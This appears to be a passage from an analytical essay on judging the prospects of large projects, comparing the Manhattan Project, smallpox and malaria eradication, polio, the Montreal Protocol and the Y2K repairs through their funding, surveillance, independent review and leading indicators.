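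The two projects also hedged differently. Most early reactors needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. The Americans chose graphite, but spent about $27 million on plants for heavy water, a more expensive alternative, in case graphite didn't work. German physicists largely gave up on graphite after measurements in 1941 suggested that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because their samples were impure. They then depended on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs damaged in February 1943 and American bombers attacked that November. The German project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

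Lack of money alone does not explain Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. According to the science writer Philip Ball in Nautilus, German scientists told their government in 1942 that a bomb was possible, but doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war. The government put its resources into the V-2 rocket instead. The scientists' doubts were reasonable, since Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before even the Americans tested a bomb.

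Germany spent little on its atomic bomb program partly because insiders expected it to fail. If governments give money to projects that experts already believe in, spending will predict success even where it does little to cause it.

The Soviet project also succeeded on a huge scale. Wellerstein cites estimates that it employed about 600,000 people, similar to the number the Manhattan Project hired by the end of 1946. But the Soviets had stolen American designs and knew that a bomb would work. These comparisons include no country that made an industrial commitment of this size during the 1940s and failed. Without such a case, nobody can tell how much confidence the commitment alone should have inspired.

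### Whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to cross the country to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project.

Hans Bethe, who later led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, checked Teller's calculations, found unjustified assumptions, and concluded that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Teller then studied the question further with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and they reported their results in LA-602.

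"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses were always larger, the reaction would die out. Where the physics was uncertain, the paper makes the more dangerous assumption. For example, it assumes that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy, and that each reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic one known at the time.

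Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all of it exploded and all of its energy went into the air. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they recommended more work because their argument was complicated and rested on few experiments.

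This was a serious check, but not an independent review. Bethe and the three authors all worked on the bomb, and secrecy prevented them from asking outsiders to check their reasoning. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, and remained classified until 1973. Teller had at least raised the fear before helping to dismiss it, and Bethe had no reason to protect Teller's calculation. But anyone who still believed in the danger would have had to persuade Groves or Oppenheimer, who were also responsible for finishing the bomb.

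There is also no good evidence that the project agreed beforehand how much risk to accept. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had set a limit of three in a million. Bethe denied that the physicists had ever calculated such a probability and said that ignition was "simply impossible". According to Nautilus, it is uncertain how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of its quotations closely match Compton's memoirs.

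The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but experts in the same field later dangerously underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it produced about 15 million.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, but assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, which produced more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

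The Castle Bravo designers made a best estimate, so leaving out an important reaction made their answer badly wrong. Teller and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit by assuming that nitrogen reacted about as readily as it could, which left less room for an overlooked reaction to make their answer wrong. A reviewer could have seen this difference before either explosion. But the Castle Bravo estimate was wrong by a factor of 2.5, and an error that large in the upper limit would have exceeded the smallest margin in the ignition report.

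## Smallpox eradication and the failed malaria campaign

Unlike the Manhattan Project, smallpox eradication has a close counterpart that failed despite as much effort, the campaign to eradicate malaria. Eradicating a disease means stopping its spread everywhere in the world, so that people no longer need to guard against it. The World Health Organization (WHO) began its malaria campaign in 1955 and its smallpox campaign in 1959, and ran both in many of the same countries.

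The malaria campaign got far more money than the smallpox campaign. Henderson and Klepac (2013), in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, put spending on malaria at more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975. The main donors withdrew in the early 1970s, and malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. The smallpox campaign, directed by the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson, cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

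The gap was even wider early on. From 1959 to 1966, $108 million of the funds at WHO's disposal went to malaria and $2.4 million to smallpox, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history that Fenner, Henderson and three colleagues published in 1988. The relative size of the budgets was therefore a poor indicator of which campaign would succeed.

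### An easier disease

Smallpox was much easier to eradicate than malaria, regardless of who ran the campaigns. Almost everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, and the few who had no symptoms did not pass it on. Survivors were immune, usually for life. One dose of vaccine gave long-term protection, and the freeze-dried form stayed potent for more than a month at 37°C.

Many people infected with malaria do not feel ill but can still infect mosquitoes. One species of the parasite can lie dormant in the liver for years, and a single infection does not make anyone immune. The campaign had no vaccine and relied mainly on spraying the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT. Scientists had reported resistant mosquitoes as early as 1951.

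Smallpox also had no animal host, which was essential to eradicating it, but this does not explain why the two campaigns ended differently. Breman, de Quadros and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, point out that four of the five malaria parasites that infect people have no other host except the mosquitoes that carry them. The table combines their comparison with Henderson's description of the vaccines.

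| | Smallpox | Polio | Malaria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infected people who become recognisably ill | Almost all | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Often few |
| Immunity after one infection | Yes | Yes, but only to one of three types | No |
| Main tool | One dose of a heat-stable vaccine | Several doses of a vaccine that heat spoils | Insecticide and drugs |

An observer could have seen much of this beforehand. By the late 1950s, vaccination had eliminated smallpox from the industrialised countries and some poorer ones. Malaria had disappeared only from more developed areas or from places where mosquitoes bred for only part of the year. WHO left most of sub-Saharan Africa out of its malaria campaign. Henderson argues in *Eradication* that large pilot programmes in the critical areas would have shown that the available tools could not eradicate malaria, and that the campaign would then never have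 started.

A working demonstration under difficult conditions is a promising leading indicator. Smallpox eradication had something close to one, but when the intensified campaign began in 1967, its staff were not certain that no animal carried the virus.

### Campaigns that lost sight of the disease

Three other eradication campaigns failed, and in each the organisers did not know for years how much disease was left.

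In 1909 a commission funded with $1 million from John D. Rockefeller set out to eradicate hookworm, an intestinal parasite, from the southern United States. The Rockefeller Foundation later extended the work to 52 countries. By 1914 the commission had screened more than two million Americans and treated 500,000. It was years before researchers checked whether the parasite was disappearing. They found that people had fewer worms than before, but infection rates had not fallen significantly.

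The foundation's campaign against yellow fever seemed close to success when nobody in the Americas reported a case from April 1927 to March 1928. Rio de Janeiro then had its first cases in 20 years. Few rural clinics had been reporting cases, so the lack of reports was weak evidence that the disease was gone. Brazil began collecting liver samples from people who had died of fevers, and these showed that yellow fever was widespread in the north-eastern countryside. In 1932 researchers found that wild animals also carried the virus, which made eradication unattainable.

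Yaws is a disfiguring bacterial disease that penicillin cures. From the mid-1950s, health workers examined 160 million people for it and treated 50 million. Henderson reports that they did not systematically track cases for the first ten years. When researchers finally tested blood samples, they found that infections without symptoms were far too common for the method to work.

Better measurement would have shown much sooner that the campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws were failing, but it probably would not have saved them, because all three diseases had hidden reservoirs of infection.

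### From counting vaccinations to counting cases

There were two attempts to eradicate smallpox, and comparing them avoids the biological differences between smallpox and malaria. During the first, from 1959 to 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working on the disease. Countries measured progress mainly by the number of vaccinations. A WHO committee considered the case reports too incomplete to be meaningful, but nobody tried to improve them.

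Several countries reported with satisfaction that they were vaccinating at least half their population every year, but smallpox continued to spread. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* describes Indian districts that reached 90% coverage and still had outbreaks. In another example of Goodhart's law, vaccinators had quotas to fill, so they often vaccinated the same schoolchildren many times and missed children who were not in school.

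*Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history, describes an early 1968 survey of 19,041 children in Central Java, a densely populated province of Indonesia. Surveyors found vaccination scars or smallpox pockmarks on 97% of children aged 5 to 14 and on 88% of all children under 15, but 46% of babies had neither.

Central Java reported 4,608 cases in 1968 and 1,689 in 1969, and the true numbers were probably several times higher. In June 1969 a second survey found no significant change in the share of people who could still catch smallpox. Reported cases nevertheless fell to 28 in 1970 and to none in 1971. Coverage, which had looked good even while smallpox was spreading, had barely changed when cases began to fall.

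The second attempt began in 1967 with a special budget of $2.4 million a year. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved it with only two votes to spare. The goal was to reach zero cases within ten years, which made the number of cases the main measure of progress. In *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history, Fenner and colleagues call this the most important difference from the earlier attempt.

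Staff still aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population, but they also tried to find and contain every outbreak. Containment teams isolated patients, vaccinated their contacts and neighbours, and tried to trace the source of the infection. In western and central Africa, teams learnt that smallpox spread more slowly than most people had thought, which gave them time to contain outbreaks. The programme there covered 21 countries, including some of the poorest and worst affected in the world, yet 17 were free of smallpox within two years.

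Containment was one of several changes in 1967, and Henderson considers reliable vaccine even more important. With help from Dutch and Canadian laboratories, WHO found that perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine meant for the programme was seriously substandard. Many manufacturers had tested their vaccine with no outside check, and the least competent were also the least careful about testing. By 1973 all the vaccine met the standard.

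Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with good vaccine before they had set up containment programmes. Vaccinators also had a new two-pronged needle, which needed only a quarter of the usual dose and took 15 minutes to learn to use.

The first attempt to eradicate smallpox faced the same virus and failed, so favourable biology was not enough. Funding, staffing, vaccine, needles and surveillance all improved within a few years of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the later success. An observer in 1966 would have learnt more from testing a few batches of vaccine than from counting millions of doses.

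### Finding the cases nobody reported

A fall in reported cases is a good sign only if people are still looking for cases. In 1967 countries reported about 132,000 smallpox cases, but the true number was probably between 10 and 15 million. WHO asked every clinic and hospital to report each week, even if it had seen no smallpox, so that supervisors could tell a place with no cases from one that had failed to report.

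In Indonesia, a doctor named Keja used simple arithmetic to estimate how many smallpox cases went unreported. Officials knew of 10,067 cases on Java in 1967 and thought the true figure might be two or three times higher. Keja began with a survey of 8,636 babies, 39 of whom had pockmarks. If the same proportion held for all roughly 2.5 million babies, about 11,000 had survived smallpox with scars.

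About 40% of infected babies died, and at least 10% of the survivors had no visible marks, so roughly 20,500 babies must have caught the disease. Babies accounted for no more than a fifth of all cases, so Java must have had at least 100,000 cases. Keja had deliberately made cautious assumptions. The health minister did not believe the figure and asked other statisticians to examine the data. They estimated 200,000 to 500,000 cases.

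In India, reports of smallpox passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late for anyone to contain the outbreak. From autumn 1973, health workers searched for cases instead. *India and the Himalayan Area*, the official history's chapter on the country, describes how each worker visited one village a day, showed people a picture of a child with smallpox, and asked village leaders, teachers, pupils and people in tea shops whether they had seen anything like it.

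Supervisors then checked the work by revisiting villages at random, and medical officers checked one village from each supervisor's area. After each search, state teams were also expected to check 100 villages, 10 markets and 30 schools. They chose the most remote villages, assuming that if the work was good there, it was probably good elsewhere. The campaign also paid rewards for reporting cases, and assessors measured how many people knew about the reward.

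| State | Cases reported in the week before the first search | Found in October 1973 | Found in November | Found in December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uttar Pradesh | 354 | 5,989 cases in 1,525 outbreaks | 1,711 in 414 | 1,148 in 331 |
| Bihar | 134 | 3,826 cases in 614 outbreaks | 2,459 in 505 | 2,619 in 405 |

The jump in October looks bigger than it was because searchers asked about the previous two months, not just one week. But India's monthly total also rose, from 1,525 cases in September to 12,908 in October, when smallpox was normally at its lowest. The 1973 total was 88,114, the highest since 1958, largely because staff were finding cases that earlier counts had missed. A rise in reported hospital errors is similarly ambiguous, since it can reflect more errors or better reporting.

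An observer needs to know how hard people searched to tell whether a rise in reported cases reflects better reporting or a worsening epidemic. In Bihar, staff visited 50% more villages in December than in October but found about a third fewer outbreaks, which suggested real progress.

Staff began 1974 optimistically, but Fenner and colleagues describe January to June as the darkest months of the programme. The programme in India would have run out of money within two or three months if China had not declined $900,000 that WHO had set aside for it. The number of special epidemiologists working in India rose from 26 in October 1973 to 86 in January 1975, and the country stopped transmission later that year.

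From 1974 staff also had targets for their own speed. They aimed to discover 75% of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and to begin containment within 48 hours of discovery. No new cases were supposed to appear more than 17 days after containment began. Managers later added so many measures that nobody could analyse all the data. Fenner and colleagues concluded that closely following a few overall indicators was more useful than following a broad range.

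### Malaria's encouraging figures

The malaria campaign had measurable goals too. An area entered the "consolidation" phase when malaria fell below one case per 1,000 people, and the "maintenance" phase after three years without any sign of transmission. The share of people in malarious areas who lived in places in either phase rose from 26% in 1959 to 59% in 1966. This outcome indicator was improving steadily shortly before the campaign failed.

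The average did not show that most of the progress came in countries that were developing rapidly or where mosquitoes did not breed all year. When a WHO committee assessed 42 national programmes separately, it found satisfactory progress in only 12.

The number of countries with endemic smallpox also fell quickly, from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973. The last five were very difficult, but by then staff had already succeeded in some of the poorest countries in Africa. Progress in the hardest places is probably a better sign than average progress, though two campaigns are weak evidence for a general rule.

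Critics of the malaria campaign also had reason to keep quiet. In the early 1950s Wilbur Downs, who studied malaria in Mexico, warned at a meeting in the health ministry that the clay in local walls broke down DDT. Fred Soper, the leading advocate of eradication, put both hands around Downs's neck and shook him. Downs's superiors ended his project soon afterwards. Downs told this story in 1981, when the campaign's failure was well known. By contrast, the smallpox staff published a candid account of their progress and problems every two or three weeks.

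### Certification by outsiders

Governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed that smallpox was gone, and some governments had concealed cases. From 1973, WHO sent international commissions of scientists to countries at least two years after the last known case. The commissioners had to decide whether local staff would have detected smallpox if it had been present, and could recommend further work if they were not satisfied.

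In 1974 Indonesia told its commission's members they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone. Most countries followed this example. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. A global commission then reviewed the evidence and concluded that smallpox was gone, and the World Health Assembly endorsed this conclusion in May 1980.

This was close to independent review. The commissioners had access to the evidence, published their conclusions, and included some of the most sceptical scientists. But WHO appointed them, and it arranged visits only when its own staff were already confident.

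Certification is a lagging indicator, but the prospect of it gave officials a reason to keep searching for smallpox when they would rather have moved staff to other diseases. Each country had to prepare a report documenting the absence of smallpox.

### Henderson's lessons

Henderson criticises the malaria campaign for its rigidity. Every country had to follow the same manual, which even specified the charts to hang on office walls. The organisers thought they already had the technology they needed, so they effectively suspended research.

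The smallpox campaign set broad, measurable goals and let countries choose how to meet them. Its staff also continued research, although senior WHO officials thought it unnecessary. They found that vaccination protected people for much longer than doctors had believed, which made revaccination less important, and they confirmed that no animal carried the virus. Researchers were completing a study of a new vaccine, in case the campaign needed it, when the last cases appeared.

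Insiders wrote this account after the campaign had succeeded. Henderson ran the campaign and helped write its official history, and Breman and colleagues had all worked on eradication or elimination programmes. In *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, Cohen (2019) reviewed 118 publications on smallpox, including many by participants. Cohen quotes a critique of the usual story that orders flowed smoothly from the top, and instead describes a collection of national programmes that each tried to solve their own problems. Parallel approaches that nobody had planned centrally may therefore have contributed to the campaign's success.

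Some of Henderson's lessons, such as having measurable goals and full-time staff, also fit the malaria campaign, so they cannot explain why only smallpox eradication succeeded. The smallpox campaign continued its research and was freer to change its methods, but the two diseases also differ biologically. Breman and colleagues argue that without a strong research programme, the malaria campaign could not respond when mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and parasites to the drug chloroquine. More research might have improved the response but still not made eradication possible.

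Henderson recalls that the smallpox campaign "hung in the balance on many occasions" and that unexpected events sometimes rescued it. He does not claim that good management guaranteed success. In 1980 he and Fenner told a conference that no other disease was a suitable candidate for eradication, and organisers of later meetings on the subject stopped inviting them. Nobody has eradicated another human disease since.

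### Polio

WHO adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988, with a deadline of 2000. Henderson calls this "an emotional rather than a rational decision", since it came without a plan or budget. The programme did have a large demonstration in the Americas, where countries were already close to eliminating polio and succeeded in 1991. But conditions in parts of Asia and Africa turned out to be much harder, so success in one region doesn't show that a programme will succeed everywhere.

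Polio is also much harder to detect than smallpox. For every child it paralyses, it infects about 150 others without paralysing them. In rare cases, the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can regain its strength and start outbreaks.

Because of this, polio staff measure the quality of their surveillance as well as the number of cases. They look for children whose limbs suddenly become limp and send the children's stool samples to a laboratory. Some children develop this kind of paralysis for other reasons, so a country with good surveillance should find at least one such case a year per 100,000 children under 15, even if it has no polio. Staff should also collect adequate samples from at least 80% of the cases they find. If a large district reports no paralysis, its staff have probably stopped looking. Smallpox staff used reports of chickenpox as a similar check.

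Surveillance can still miss the virus, which once circulated undetected in Sudan for up to five years.

The programme extended its deadline in 2000, 2004, 2007 and 2010. It then gained an Independent Monitoring Board, a small group of outside experts led by Liam Donaldson, England's former chief medical officer. The board publishes blunt assessments of the programme's progress, and in 2011 it correctly concluded that the programme was not on track to stop transmission by the end of 2012. The missed deadlines made this easy to predict, but the programme's leaders were still officially committed to the date.

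Polio case counts close to zero have been a poor guide to how long the rest of the eradication work will take. Countries reported only six cases of wild polio in 2021, but Pakistan and Afghanistan reported 99 in 2024. That year the programme postponed its target for certifying the end of wild polio to 2027. Polio is still not eradicated in 2026, 38 years into an effort that was supposed to take 12.

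## The ozone layer and the Y2K bug

The hard part of protecting the ozone layer and fixing the Y2K bug was persuading thousands of companies and government offices to adopt a fix in time. Engineers already had a fix or could develop one within a few years. Polio has posed a similar problem, since health workers have had a vaccine since 1955 and much of their difficulty has been getting it to every child.

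The results of the ozone effort are easier to check than those of the Y2K effort. Scientists can measure ozone-destroying gases in air samples. The Y2K repairs faced their main public test on 1 January 2000, when very little went wrong, and people still disagree about why.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light, and most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges, spray cans and foam, could destroy ozone. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, but ultraviolet light there splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can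 destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any ozone loss. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but it lowered the estimate to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, mostly stopped researching substitutes around 1980. An observer in 1984 would have seen both concern and effort declining.

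In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% in a decade. No model had predicted this. They had measured the ozone from the ground with a type of instrument that dates from the 1920s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software flagged them as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British team published.

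Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before they had proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Research aircraft were still flying through the hole, and scientists announced the decisive results two weeks after the signing. The protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont said within days that it would stop making CFCs.

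The target set by the 1987 Montreal Protocol was too weak. If governments had never changed it, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising in the twenty-first century. Anyone judging the treaty in 1987 would have needed to look at how easily governments could tighten it.

### Panels, reports and revisions

*Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) describes three standing panels that advise the governments. One assesses the science of the ozone layer, another assesses the effects on health and the environment, and the third assesses technology and economics, including which uses of a chemical have a workable substitute. They report at least every four years. Governments can then speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers without ratifying a new agreement.

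| Year | What governments agreed |
| --- | --- |
| 1987 | Industrialised countries would halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century |
| 1990 | Industrialised countries would stop by 2000, and a new fund would help developing countries |
| 1992 | Industrialised countries would stop by 1996 |
| 2016 | Countries would cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

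Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. The treaty now covers nearly 100 substances.

Preparing a scientific assessment takes years. According to a timeline from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), outside reviewers received the second draft of the 2026 report in late April, and the summary was reviewed at a meeting in Geneva in July. The technology panel is less independent because many of its members have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals. These members know best whether a substitute works, but their employers may profit from the answer.

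Each country also reports how much of each chemical it produces, imports and exports every year. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that supports the treaty, puts the phase-out at 99.5% by this measure.

Expert panels and national reports aren't enough by themselves. The climate treaties have both, yet global carbon dioxide emissions are far higher than when governments signed the first treaty in 1992. CFCs were easier to phase out because only a few dozen companies made them, and most users could switch without replacing a country's energy system.

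### Whether the treaty produced the substitutes

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes the common claim that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because companies already had good substitutes, which made it cheap to agree. Research on substitutes increased after 1987, and there would have been little reason for that if they had been ready.

Dugoua compared molecules that could replace CFCs with others that had similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. The restrictions triggered a substantial increase in research and innovation on the substitutes, and the comparison makes a general boom in chemistry an unlikely explanation. It is less able to separate the treaty's effect from that of the discovery of the ozone hole two years earlier, which would also have drawn chemists to CFC substitutes and not to the other molecules. DuPont had restarted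 its own research in 1986, when regulation began to look likely.

In this case, an observer who waited for a large research effort before expecting governments to act would have waited too long. Companies had little reason to develop a more expensive substitute until they expected a law to create a market for it. Low spending on substitutes in 1984 showed that nobody was trying very hard, but it was weak evidence of how difficult the chemistry would be.

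### CFC-11

By 2010 no country was supposed to be making CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Old foam and fridges would continue to leak it, but in smaller amounts each year.

Scientists can detect new emissions of CFC-11 because sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 2% of the world's supply each year. If the amount in the air falls more slowly than that, something is still emitting it. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although reported production was close to zero. Leaks from old products could not easily explain an increase, so the researchers concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

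Global measurements could not show who was emitting the extra CFC-11. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan, which are close enough to detect polluted air from neighbouring countries. They traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas.

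China's government tightened enforcement. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012.

National reports had missed the new production. The air samples revealed it, but the 2018 paper came about five years after the increase began. Scientists could locate the source only because it happened to be upwind of two monitoring stations. Dulguerov and colleagues note that the treaty's scientific panel later judged regional monitoring too sparse to trace unexpected emissions.

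A similar mismatch now exists for HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. It is a powerful greenhouse gas but does not threaten the ozone layer. Known sources and the amounts countries report destroying imply emissions of between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes a year, but air measurements in 2023 implied about 14,200 tonnes. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

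Companies can also damage the ozone layer while obeying the treaty. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) revisited that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's summary, *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates, the emissions could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). A country could report zero consumption while its factories still emitted these gases.

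### Reading the ozone hole

The size of the ozone hole is the most obvious outcome indicator, but a single year's figure is nearly useless. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades, and the amount of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres during the peak season.

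NOAA (2026) attributes the larger hole to an unusually large and strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica each winter. The treaty had not begun to fail. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

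The amount of those chemicals in the stratosphere is a steadier indicator, and it changes before the ozone does. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The assessment published in 2022 projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

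Reimann and colleagues' estimate implies that the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover around 2073, or 2066 without the extra emissions. Even 2066 is much later than WMO's date of 2040 for most of the world, so the two evidently use different measures of recovery, and the seven-year delay is more informative than the recovery date.

These forecasts depend on instruments that need decades of maintenance. Scientists need measurements accurate to within 1% to 3%, and must recalibrate one common type of ground instrument every two years. A regional calibration centre in Japan has closed. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

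A prevented disaster can't be observed, but atmospheric scientists can estimate what would have happened without the treaty. In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and that world lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. A simulation can be wrong, as the forecasts of the early 1980s were, but researchers can test this kind of model against the real atmosphere as chlorine rises and falls. Nobody had a comparable model of what unrepaired computers would have done in 2000.

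### The Y2K bug

Early programmers often stored years as two digits, because computer memory was expensive. To find the age of someone born in 1965, a program running in 1999 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. It might then fail to pay a pension, put records in the wrong order or stop working.

The two main ways to fix a date were to store all four digits of the year or to have the program treat low numbers, such as 00 to 29, as years in the 2000s. Either repair was easy once someone had found the date. It was harder to find every date in millions of lines of old code, sometimes with no documentation and with the original programmers long retired, and then to check that repaired systems could still exchange data. Some industrial equipment also contained chips that tracked the date, and at first nobody knew how many of them mattered.

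Unlike most hard problems, the Y2K bug allowed a realistic rehearsal. Staff could set a computer's clock forward to 31 December 1999 and see what happened. In spring 1999 about 400 American financial firms did this together, simulating trades on dates around the new year, and date faults affected only about 0.02% of the transactions. This fault rate was probably the best kind of leading indicator available, because it measured what people cared about, in working systems, nine months before the deadline.

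### Tracking the repairs

From 1997, the White House budget office collected quarterly reports from 24 large departments and agencies. Each had to list its "mission-critical" systems, the ones it could not do its job without, and state how many could handle the year 2000. A House subcommittee chaired by Stephen Horn used the reports to give each one a letter grade.

| Date | Mission-critical systems reported ready | Horn's overall grade at about that time | Agencies' estimate of total cost |
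| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1997 | 21% | – | $2.8bn |
| May 1998 | 40% | F | $5.0bn |
| November 1998 | 61% | D | $6.4bn |
| February 1999 | 79% | C+ | $6.8bn |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | B+ | $8.5bn |

In May 1998 the government did not look on track. It had gained 19 percentage points in a year, and at that rate it would have reached only about 71% by the end of 1999. Horn's staff made similar projections for each department, in which some would not finish until well into the next decade. The projections were badly wrong because progress sped up. Repaired systems count as ready only after testing, so months of work can show up all at once. Agencies also had more money and much more political attention by then. In February 1998 President Clinton had put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge of a council to coordinate the work.

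Agencies could also raise their percentage of ready systems by shortening the list of mission-critical systems, which fell from 7,336 in May 1998 to about 6,200 a year later. This explains little of the improvement, because the 2,914 systems that were ready in May 1998 would have been 47% of the shorter list instead of 40% of the original.

False reports were a bigger problem. The Defense Department's inspector general examined systems that the department had reported as ready in November 1997, and estimated that almost three-quarters of them lacked proper certification. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Agriculture Department had counted 15 systems as ready when their replacements were still under development or only planned. Agencies had an incentive to exaggerate, as AI companies do when they report on their own safety.

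The budget office therefore told agencies to have someone other than the repair team verify the work, much as outside commissions had checked that countries were free of smallpox. Some agencies hired contractors and others used their own inspectors general. A contractor paid by the agency is only partly independent, but the auditors could see the evidence and published what they found. They caught errors in 1998, early enough for managers to act on them.

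Auditors also pressed agencies to plan for failure. By spring 1998, few had drafted plans for continuing to pay benefits or control air traffic if a repaired system broke down. By late 1999, the large agencies had such plans and had arranged for staff to be on duty over the new year. Horn's later grades took contingency planning into account. A contingency plan is useful even if the percentages are wrong, so it is worth tracking separately.

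### What failed

The faults that appeared in January 2000 were mostly small. The US Naval Observatory, which keeps the country's official time, briefly displayed the year as 19100 on its website. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a film as 100 years late. Radiation-monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant, but the reactor was safe. Perhaps the most serious American failure was at a ground station that processed pictures from spy satellites. The station worked poorly for several days.

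The worst known harm to patients from the Y2K bug went unnoticed until May 2000. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four women wrongly classed as low-risk had babies with the condition. A count of failures from the first week of January would have missed this one, along with any other program that kept running but produced plausible wrong answers.

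Fixing the Y2K bug cost far more. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates were typically $300 billion or more.

### Whether the effort was necessary

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, countries and firms that did little should have suffered one. Italy started late, Russia spent very little, and many small businesses decided to wait and fix whatever broke. The American government was worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia and three of its neighbours before the new year. These countries and businesses all came through about as well as the countries that had spent the most.

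Quiggin also noted that many governments and companies began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new date months early. Those days passed with little trouble too. Quiggin attributed the spending to the incentives of the officials in charge, who would face little criticism for spending too much on repairs but could be blamed for a catastrophe if they spent too little.

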